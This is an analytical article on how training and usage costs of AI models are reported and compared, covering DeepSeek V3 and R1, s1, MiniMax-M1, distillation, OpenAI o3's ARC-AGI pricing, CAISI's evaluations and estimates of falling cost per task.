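As the figure spread, writers compared it with amounts of uncertain origin. A survey, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), contrasts $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPU-hours for GPT-4o, so readers can't tell whether the two amounts cover the same work. In one case in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a language model acting as a fact-checker called the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek's paper did not contain, although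 a table in the paper gives it. The human reviewers still marked the verdict as correct because the statement under review had also inflated the GPU-hours a thousandfold.

Wider public attention came only after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. In the following week Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, according to Amodei. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the mood in the industry and the financial markets as "hysteria". The worry was that developers would buy fewer chips if a leading model needed so little computing power.

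The $5.6 million figure cannot by itself explain the fall in the share price, because DeepSeek had published it a month earlier and it did not include R1's additional training. Amodei suspects that R1 attracted so much notice partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning. Investors may have been reacting to the model's quality, its low price, or its Chinese origin, and we cannot tell which from the share price alone.

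The worry about demand was also weak because developers can use a gain in efficiency to train a better model for the same money. Amodei argued that they nearly always do, and called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Spending on the largest training runs kept growing. Six months later, xAI released Grok 4, whose final run cost an estimated $500 million. Rental prices for existing chips are more ambiguous evidence. SemiAnalysis wrote at the end of January that DeepSeek's models were already pushing up H100 rental prices, but its own average of those prices had fallen by more than a quarter by July 2025.

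### SemiAnalysis' estimate of $1.6 billion

The best-known rebuttal of the $5.6 million figure appeared within days. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. The rest were presumably H20s, a weaker version that Nvidia could still sell in China. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, serving models, research and training.

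Several facts make a large fleet likely. High-Flyer invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the export restrictions, and DeepSeek mentioned access to tens of thousands of GPUs in its job advertisements. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and a team of that size needs many chips for its experiments. Interconnects estimates that a year of DeepSeek's operations costs around $500 million, though with wide uncertainty. The price per chip is also reasonable, since $1.6 billion divided by 50,000 is $32,000 for each chip with its server, which would fit a mixture of H100s and cheaper H20s.

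The count of 50,000 chips is weakly supported. Patel and colleagues introduce it with "we believe" and refer readers to one of SemiAnalysis' commercial products for the detailed analysis. They also mention further H20s on order, which leaves some doubt about how many chips DeepSeek already had. They are surer of a lower amount, writing that they are "confident" the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Amodei's essay also mentions 50,000 chips, but it doesn't independently confirm the count, because he took the number from press reports and cites SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips.

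Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek having 10,000 H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. DeepSeek has disclosed little about its other hardware. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for V3 could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the deployment to just over 2,000. Their account covers one cluster and does not rule out others.

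By the grades of evidence set out earlier, the $1.6 billion is an outside estimate with few published inputs, while others can largely recompute the GPU-hours. But even if SemiAnalysis is exactly right, its estimate does not conflict with DeepSeek's $5.6 million. If DeepSeek uses 50,000 chips for four years, they provide 1.75 billion GPU-hours, of which V3's 2.788 million are 0.16%. If the $944 million covers the same four years, V3's share of the combined $2.54 billion is about $4 million, somewhat less than DeepSeek's figure. An H800 costs more than an H20, so the true share would be higher, but still in the millions.

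Patel and colleagues call the $6 million headline "wrong" and compare it to quoting one item from a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They have a point, because newspapers had used the figure as the cost of competing with OpenAI, which includes research. One of V3's main innovations, a way of compressing the memory that attention uses, took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek never said its $5.576 million covered such research, and the $1.6 billion does not show that DeepSeek misreported the cost of the run.

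### Amodei's argument from the cost trend

Some commentators accepted the $5.6 million figure and concluded that DeepSeek had done for a few million dollars what cost American companies billions. Amodei replied that a good part of the saving was predictable. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the American models people compared with V3, were most of a year older, so by the time of V3 a model of equal quality should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, by about a factor of two in training cost. Together, these factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train without any unusual breakthrough.

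If Amodei's "few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet meant $30 million, DeepSeek's run was 5.4 times cheaper, a smaller drop than the trend predicts. If it meant $45 million, the run was eight times cheaper. This supports his conclusion that V3 was "on-trend at best", provided the two companies counted the same costs.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated the improvement from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year. He thinks progress has sped up since, and the older figure excludes better hardware and more efficient use of it. But at a rate of 1.68, with the same factor of two for quality, the expected saving over a year would be only 3.4-fold, and DeepSeek would have done better than the trend. The factor of two is also Amodei's own judgement, based partly on Anthropic's internal tests, and V3 beat the American models on some tests.

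He has a stake in the answer, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to argue for strict controls on chip exports to China. That argument would be harder to make if a few thousand restricted chips were enough to match American models. But he also praised DeepSeek's engineering as "genuine and impressive" and accepted its cost figure, when casting doubt on it would have suited Anthropic better. His claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American developers is less secure, because it relies on the same reported 50,000 chips.

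## DeepSeek-R1, s1 and MiniMax-M1: the cost of the last training stage

The $5.6 million figure for V3 left out research but covered training a model from scratch. Three well-known claims from 2025 cover only the training that turned an existing model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek put this cost at $294,000 for R1, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, put it at $534,700 for M1. Headlines gave "under $50" for s1, a model built mainly by university researchers. The arithmetic behind all three figures is sound, but in each case somebody had already paid far more for the model that the training started from.

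### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying what it had cost. The figure came out in September, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists GPU-hours for three items and prices them at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek had used for V3. The last two rows of the table add the V3 base model but exclude V3's own post-training.

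| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total in the R1 paper | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| V3 base model | 2,783,000 | $5,566,000 |
| Total including the base model | 2,930,000 | $5,860,000 |

Including the base model makes the total 20 times as large.

More than two thirds of the $294,000 went on R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions. Simple rules scored its answers, such as checking the final number or running the code, and training favoured answers that scored above the average for the same question. Comparing answers with the average was cheaper than the usual method, which needs a second model of similar size to predict the scores. R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed languages,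 so DeepSeek used cleaned-up examples of its output to start R1's training in a more readable style.

The GPU-hours match the running times in the paper: 512 chips for 198 hours make 101,376 GPU-hours, and 512 chips for about 80 hours make 40,960. The paper doesn't specify whether the R1 row includes the final fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, but the difference is small. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so two or three passes through them at V3's pretraining speed would take at most 2,300 GPU-hours and cost less than $5,000.

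The table leaves out earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, the people who checked the data, and the researchers' salaries. R1's cost is also hard to separate completely from V3's, because R1 reused some of V3's fine-tuning examples and V3's post-training had used data from an early version of R1.

Some press coverage compared this figure with the cost of whole models. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* said the amount was much lower than figures reported for American rivals. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says under its headline that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, though the article itself explains that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model.

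### Epoch AI's earlier estimate

Eight months before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that the GPU time needed to get from V3 to R1 cost about $1 million. Its calculation starts with the amount of text R1-Zero wrote during training:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Epoch AI allowed 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token, half for generating it and half for training on it. That comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as they had in pretraining. R1 needed a second round of reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI did not double the estimate, because it thought it might have assumed twice the actual number of questions.

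The disclosed total is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. The estimate covers only R1-Zero, though, and the disclosed cost of that model is $202,000, a fifth of the estimate. The number of answers per step probably explains more than the whole gap. Epoch AI took its figure of 65,536 from DeepSeek's earlier work and called it the biggest source of uncertainty. For a smaller model trained in a similar way, Guo and colleagues report only 32 questions per step with 16 answers each, or 512 answers.

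If R1-Zero's steps were the same size, the model generated about 16 billion tokens, and the run would have taken about 4,000 GPU-hours at pretraining speed. DeepSeek reports 101,000 GPU-hours. On these assumptions, Epoch AI overestimated the computation 128-fold and the speed of the chips about 26-fold, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

Such a low speed is plausible because many chips may have to wait for the longest answers to finish. With the smaller model's settings, the run would have had 500 rounds of generating answers and training on them, each lasting about 24 minutes. An answer of the maximum length, 32,768 tokens, takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1.

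Epoch AI had also checked its estimate against DeepSeek's prices, but it used the same token count for both, so the check could not show that the count was too high. Buying 2 trillion tokens of V3's output would have cost between $600,000 and $2.2 million, which seemed to agree with the estimate. For reinforcement learning, GPU-hours are a much better basis for a cost figure than an outsider's count of FLOP.

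### s1 and the "under $50" headline

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model that had already been post-trained, and trained it on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and answers. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours.

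The run cost $14 at $2 per GPU-hour and $27 at SemiAnalysis' average price for the end of 2024. "Under $50" is therefore true of the run at any price up to about $7 per GPU-hour, but the run relied on a good deal of work that others had paid for.

| What the team used | Who had paid for it |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | Alibaba |
| Gemini Flash Thinking, which wrote the reasoning and answers | Google |
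| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which graded trial answers and sorted questions by subject | Anthropic |
| Most of the questions, from existing collections | The people who compiled them |
| A computing cluster used for part of the work | Stanford University |

The starting model was by far the most expensive part. Pretraining a dense model with 32 billion parameters takes about 155,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens at the average speed of Meta's and DeepSeek's chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $310,000 per trillion tokens. Models like this one are trained on many trillions of tokens, so Alibaba probably spent millions of dollars.

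The headline figure left out some of the team's own costs. The team collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer all of them. It then removed faulty examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and picked the final 1,000 to cover many subjects, with a preference for long reasoning. If Gemini's reasoning averaged 5,000 tokens per question and cost $2.20 per million tokens, the price of R1's output, answering the full set cost about $650. The team also trained a comparison model on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the headline run.

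The total should include the cost of making the whole pool of examples, even the unused ones, because the team needed a large pool to choose from to get the headline result. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the model trained on the chosen 1,000 examples scored 50%, while a model trained on 1,000 examples picked at random scored 37%.

The finished model scored 57% on AIME, compared with 27% for the Qwen model it started from. It did better than o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, which scored 45%, but worse than the full o1, which scored 74%. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was already present in Qwen and that their training only activated it. If so, s1's performance came mostly from Alibaba's training of Qwen.

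The cheap s1 run reproduced only part of what OpenAI had built. Muennighoff and colleagues reported that s1, like o1, did better when it reasoned for longer. They controlled the length by cutting the model off at a limit, or by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise have stopped. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the pattern comes largely from the cutting off, which lowers the scores of the shorter answers. In one of the s1 paper's own tests, adding "Wait" twice raised the AIME score by one problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning, such as R1, learn to reason for longer and go beyond their earlier best scores.

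### MiniMax-M1 and its developer's accounts

MiniMax released M1 in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that the full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in GPU rental. Three weeks on 512 GPUs is about 258,000 GPU-hours, which works out to $2.07 per GPU-hour, so the figures are consistent with each other.

The run was the last of several stages. MiniMax started from Text-01, its earlier model with 45.9 billion active parameters, and pretrained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If MiniMax's chips were as fast as DeepSeek's, this stage used 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.5 million at the same rental price, more than six times the headline amount. MiniMax then fine-tuned the model on examples of long reasoning. The original pretraining of Text-01 and the experiments add to the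 cost. In one experiment, MiniMax tested its new training algorithm on a Qwen model and found that it needed half as many steps as a rival method. The team also had to fix a numerical mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them, which had stopped the model from improving.

MiniMax later applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, so its spending is public. In the draft prospectus, MiniMax separates the cloud computing it bought for training from its other research costs. "Training" here includes experiments, evaluation and early prototypes.

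| Period | Cloud computing for training | All research and development |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2024 (unaudited) | $103.1 million | $138.7 million |
| Full year 2024 | $140.6 million | $189.0 million |
| January–September 2025 | $142.4 million | $180.3 million |
| October 2024–September 2025 (calculated) | $179.9 million | $230.6 million |

M1's run probably took place in 2025, so the 2024 totals are the wrong comparison. The $534,700 was 0.4% of what MiniMax spent on cloud computing for training in the first nine months of 2025. That spending averaged $11 million every three weeks, about 20 times the cost of M1's three-week run. The last row adds the final quarter of 2024, when MiniMax was probably still working on Text-01.

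None of these totals is the cost of M1 alone. The prospectus also lists video, speech and music models from the same period, as well as M2, M1's successor, and it does not divide the spending between them, so the cost of M1's computing can be given only as a range. It was more than the $4 million estimated here for M1's two largest late stages, and a good deal less than the $180 million that MiniMax spent on all training in those twelve months.

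The prospectus includes MiniMax's *Accountants' Report on Historical Financial Information*, which covers 2022 to 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, so its totals are almost as reliable as audited accounts, though the prospectus is still a draft. The $534,700 figure is MiniMax's own, but anyone can recompute it. MiniMax trains on rented clusters, so its rental price is closer to what it actually spent than DeepSeek's hypothetical $2 was.

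### How distillation moves costs

s1 is an example of distillation across companies, with Gemini as the teacher and a Qwen model as the student. DeepSeek did something similar with R1, using the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models. For the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, this would take 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours at typical pretraining speed, or at most about $4,000. The student scored 73% on AIME, not far below R1's 80%. R1 and its base model together had cost $5.86 million to train.

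DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so its own accounts included the teacher's full cost. When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer pays only for the teacher's output. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $9,500 at R1's price and $259,000 at o1's price of $60 per million output tokens. The o1 amount is nearly as much as DeepSeek's total cost figure for R1. Whether such a payment covers a reasonable share of the teacher's development cost depends on the price and the number of other customers paying it.

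It is more useful to name the teacher next to the student's cost than to add the full cost of Gemini to s1's. Google would have trained Gemini anyway, and adding its cost to every model that learned from it would count the same money many times. Naming the teacher tells readers that the low figure is only available to someone who has a strong model to copy. The choice of teacher also affects the result, since Muennighoff and colleagues got a better model when they replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's.

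Epoch AI points out that a limited amount of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner. This gives developers a reason to protect their models' output, and may be why OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning secret.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the engineers who made such claims presented no evidence. DeepSeek's later account of its methods is about hardware and efficiency, so it can't show where the training data came from, although the article argues that it should settle the matter.

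During Nature's peer review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly, though DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

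Scientific American reports that two outside researchers found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but said that other groups' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's recipe works without OpenAI's examples. This shows that copying was unnecessary but doesn't rule it out, and DeepSeek has not published the training data that might.

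The American companies made further accusations in February 2026, after DeepSeek's answers to Nature. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's numbers are more specific than anything in the 2025 reports, but they come from its own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accuse.

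Even if all the accusations are true, they don't make the reported GPU-hours wrong. The three items in the R1 paper would still have taken 147,000 GPU-hours. But some of the models' quality would have come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending, so the low figures would be weaker evidence of the Chinese developers' own efficiency.

### When the incremental figure is the right one

The cost of the last stage is the right figure for someone who already has the starting model. A university that can download Qwen for free needs to budget for a training run like s1's, which took 7 GPU-hours, but not for Alibaba's cost of training Qwen. The last-stage cost is also the right figure for comparing two methods that start from the same model, such as training on 1,000 examples and training on 59,000.

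The cost of the last training stage also matters for safety policy, because once a capable base model is openly available, that cost determines who can add an ability to it. A regulator who wants to know how many groups could turn an open-weight model into a reasoning model will learn more from R1's $294,000 than from $5.86 million, and may learn still more from the few thousand dollars for a distilled model.

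The incremental figure is misleading when comparing R1 with a model trained from scratch, or when estimating what it would cost a newcomer to build R1 without V3. Both uses must include the base model's cost. A developer that uses one base model for several products could reasonably divide its cost among them. Splitting the base model's cost equally between V3 and R1 would give R1 a total of about $3.1 million.

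The last stage is not always as cheap as it was for the 2025 models. The reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam model in 2026 took up to 7 million GPU-hours, nearly 50 times R1's total and more than twice what DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3.

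## OpenAI's o3 and the gap between price per token and cost per task

Customers usually compare the cost of using models by list price per token. This works badly for reasoning models, because customers pay for the reasoning as output even when the developer hides most of it, as OpenAI does. A model that uses many reasoning tokens can therefore cost more per task than one whose price per token is several times as high.

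Cost per task avoids this problem by counting all the tokens, but it also depends on assumptions. Within a year, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, put the cost of one test of OpenAI's o3 at $20 per puzzle, then about $200, then $26, although the number of tokens had not changed.

### A low price and a high bill

Suppose a customer sends the same task to two hypothetical models, A and B. B costs a fifth as much per token as A but produces much longer reasoning.

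| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million tokens, input / output | $3 / $15 | $0.60 / $3 |
| Input tokens | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hidden reasoning tokens | 1,500 | 24,500 |
| Tokens in the visible answer | 500 | 500 |
| Cost per attempt | 4.5 cents | 7.8 cents |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 90% | 75% |
| Cost per correct answer | 5.0 cents | 10.4 cents |

The last row is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, because customers pay for failed attempts too. This assumes the customer can recognise a wrong answer at no cost and try again. If a person has to check each answer, B's disadvantage is larger than the table shows.

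On an easier task, the order can reverse. If both models need only 600 output tokens, A costs 2.4 cents and B about half a cent. Price lists don't show how many tokens each model will use, so buyers have to measure that on tasks like their own.

### Three prices for one test

ARC Prize's puzzles, called ARC-AGI, are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each shows a few examples of a pattern, and the solver must apply it to a new case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for a preview version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it with 6 attempts at each puzzle and again with 1,024. On 100 unpublished puzzles, the model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts, using 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, using 57 million tokens per puzzle. It used about 56,000 tokens per attempt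 in both tests.

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price. The software developer Simon Willison recorded the original figure of $6,677 for six attempts at each of 400 public puzzles (Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). Those attempts used 111 million tokens, so the rate was $60 per million, which was o1's output price. ARC Prize at first gave no dollar figure for the larger test, saying only that it took about 172 times as much computation.

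On 24 March 2025, ARC Prize began estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high as the price it had used before. It thought o3's real costs were closer to those of o1-pro, then the most expensive model in the industry, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. In December 2025, it switched again, to the price of o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computation.

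The next table applies these prices and o3's own prices to the same tokens. It uses one rate for every token, as ARC Prize does.

| Price applied | Per million tokens | 6 attempts, per puzzle | 1,024 attempts, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (ARC Prize's first choice) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (from March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (from December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |
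| o3 before its June 2025 price cut | $40 | $13 | $2,280 |
| o3 after the cut | $8 | $2.70 | $456 |

The highest total in each column is 75 times the lowest. The last two rows are only illustrations, because the o3 that OpenAI sold was a different model from the preview.

The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that o3's extreme cost made its results less impressive, and many people had replied that the price would soon come down. By April 2025, ARC Prize had raised its cost estimate tenfold because it now assumed that o3 was priced like o1-pro. Ord (2025) described this as a rise in the price itself, but only the assumption had changed. The new estimate also put the result over the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, since even six attempts at each of the 100 puzzles would have cost about $20,000 at o1-pro's price.

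Whether o3 was cheaper than a person also depends on which price is used. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. At o1's price, o3 with six attempts cost four times as much as a person, and at o1-pro's price it cost 40 times as much. At the price OpenAI charged for o3 from June 2025, it cost about half as much as a person.

The o3-pro price may still be too high for this test. It may be higher than o3's because each billed token covers more computation, such as extra attempts the customer never sees. If so, applying it to a token count that already includes every attempt counts some of the work twice. ARC Prize also seems to have missed a row when it updated its results. The page still gives $167 per puzzle for six attempts on the public set, a figure based on o1-pro's price. At o3-pro's price, it would be $22.

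All of these amounts are retail prices, and OpenAI has not disclosed what the test cost the company. ARC Prize still estimates some costs from another model's price. A note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks these as provisional estimates based on the price of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### The 80% price cut

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it differed from the preview. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of ARC Prize's public training puzzles, but it did not train the released model directly on them and tuned that model for chat and other products. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 53% at medium effort, far below the preview's 75.7%. Treating the difference between the preview's cost and the released model's price as a saving ignores the difference in ability between the two models.

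On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut o3's list price from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens, as Willison (2025) reported. The size of the cut made some users suspect that OpenAI had substituted a weaker model. OpenAI denied this: "We optimized our inference stack that serves o3. Same exact model—just cheaper." ARC Prize then repeated its tests and "observed no difference in performance". Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance* quotes both statements and concludes that OpenAI had made the model cheaper to serve.

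The retest is good evidence that customers got the same quality, at least on these puzzles. It is not evidence about OpenAI's costs, because the company may have funded part of the cut by accepting a lower margin. It had a commercial reason to do so. Google was charging $1.25 for input and $10 for output for Gemini 2.5 Pro on shorter prompts, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* (2025) described the cut as putting OpenAI in more direct price competition.

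The same model solving the same task uses about the same number of tokens, so customers' cost per task also fell by 80%. A change in list price is a reliable guide to the change in cost per task when the model stays the same.

### CAISI's comparisons of DeepSeek and American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has twice compared the cost of DeepSeek's models with that of American ones. In the first evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. To compare costs, it used 13 performance benchmarks and matched V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, with an American model that performed similarly. The American model cost 35% less on average, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds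 Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI matched models by performance, which is a better method than comparing list prices, but its finding covered only one American model at DeepSeek's level. The leading American models solved more tasks and may well have cost more. Public descriptions of the result were broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates", and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* said that DeepSeek's models had higher operating costs than "leading U.S. models".

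Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the evaluation did not include DeepSeek's V3.2, released the same week. Testing takes time, so this is hardly CAISI's fault, but it shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. CAISI's independence is a more serious concern, because it was carrying out President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary" AI.

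CAISI's second comparison, unlike its first, favoured DeepSeek, which suggests that CAISI does publish such results. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark (CAISI, 2026). This range is more useful to a buyer than an average because it shows that which model is cheaper depends on the task.

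The list prices alone would not have settled the question:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much per token for new input, 23% less for output and about a fifth as much for cached input. Output makes up nearly all the cost of a short exam question that needs long reasoning, so V4 Pro would be 23% cheaper if both models wrote the same number of tokens. It would have to write about 39% fewer tokens to be 53% cheaper, and 82% more to be 41% more expensive. A model working as an agent rereads its earlier steps many times, so the low price of cached input could produce a large saving by itself.

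CAISI calculated each model's average cost only over the tasks that both models solved. This compares them on the same work but leaves out what customers spend on failures, which can be expensive. In its tests of o3, ARC Prize found that wrong answers tended to use more tokens than right ones. Under CAISI's method, a model that fails quickly and one that fails after an hour of reasoning could have the same average cost.

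CAISI chose its reference model by excluding American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The per-token price filter is also a problem because it could exclude a model with expensive tokens but short reasoning, like model A in the invented example, even if that model was the cheapest per task.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on GPUs it rented or owned but priced the tokens at DeepSeek's published rates. The comparison therefore measures what customers would pay DeepSeek and OpenAI, not what either company spends to serve its models. CAISI has since tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with its British counterpart, UK AISI, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains no cost comparison.

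### How fast the price of a given score is falling

Epoch AI has tried to measure how the cost per task changes over time. For successive dates since 2023, its researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter. At that rate, the cost falls to 8% of its original level in a year, a 13-fold drop.

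The best-known example uses GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, by their dating, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents per question. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at roughly 725-fold.

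This example is far from typical. A 725-fold drop in just under 18 months is about 90-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen about 42-fold in that time. The rate may be even higher, because Roodman and Bye date o3's release to 31 January 2025, while ARC Prize dates it to 16 April, which would shorten the period. If Roodman and Bye used o3's original list price, OpenAI's price cut in June 2025 accounts for a factor of five in the drop.

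The estimate measures what customers pay, so it counts falling margins as progress, just as it does better chips or software. Tabarrok goes further, writing that frontier models are becoming cheaper "to run" at any given level of performance. Over several years, he is almost certainly right. A price that falls 13-fold a year drops about 2,200-fold in three years. If a seller went from charging ten times its cost to charging half its cost, that would explain only a factor of 20. Most of the remaining factor of 110 must come from serving the same quality more cheaply. Over a single year, though, a change in margins could explain much of the drop.

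The trend is also in the lowest price, not the average, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. A company that switches to the best available model every few months may not save money, because it is buying better performance each time and the new model may use more tokens.

Other estimates of the yearly drop range from threefold to several thousandfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues of the cost of getting a correct answer to a mathematics problem. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses costs per task measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A LessWrong post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, uses the Aider Polyglot programming benchmark and cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis.

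| Estimate | Drop per year |
|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 3-fold |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH 500 | 25-fold |
| Roodman, five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro, Artificial Analysis' cost per task | about 30-fold |
| Earlier Epoch AI analysis, mostly science and general knowledge | 9- to 900-fold |
| LessWrong post, Aider Polyglot | 31- to 3,200-fold |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* describes the earlier Epoch AI analysis as measuring token prices at a given level of performance. If a newer model reaches the same score with cheaper tokens but generates ten times as many, the fall in token price overstates the fall in cost per task by a factor of ten.

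The range in the last row comes entirely from the choice of statistical method. The post fitted lines to the same data in three ways, minimising the errors along one axis, along the other, or at right angles to the line. Depending on the method, the cost halved every 2.43, 1.41 or 1.03 months. Compounded over a year, those rates give drops of 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold. A yearly rate based on few data points and a short period can therefore change greatly with the fitting method. Roodman's estimate uses five benchmarks and about three years of data, which makes it the best of these as a general average, but it is a poor forecast for any particular task.

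### Why cost-per-task results differ

Most reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they think. ARC Prize tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini at two effort settings on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. The last column shows the cost divided by the score.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | 1.6% | $0.05 | $3 |
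| o4-mini, medium | 2.3% | $0.23 | $10 |
| o3, low | 1.9% | $1.22 | $64 |
| o3, medium | 2.9% | $2.52 | $87 |

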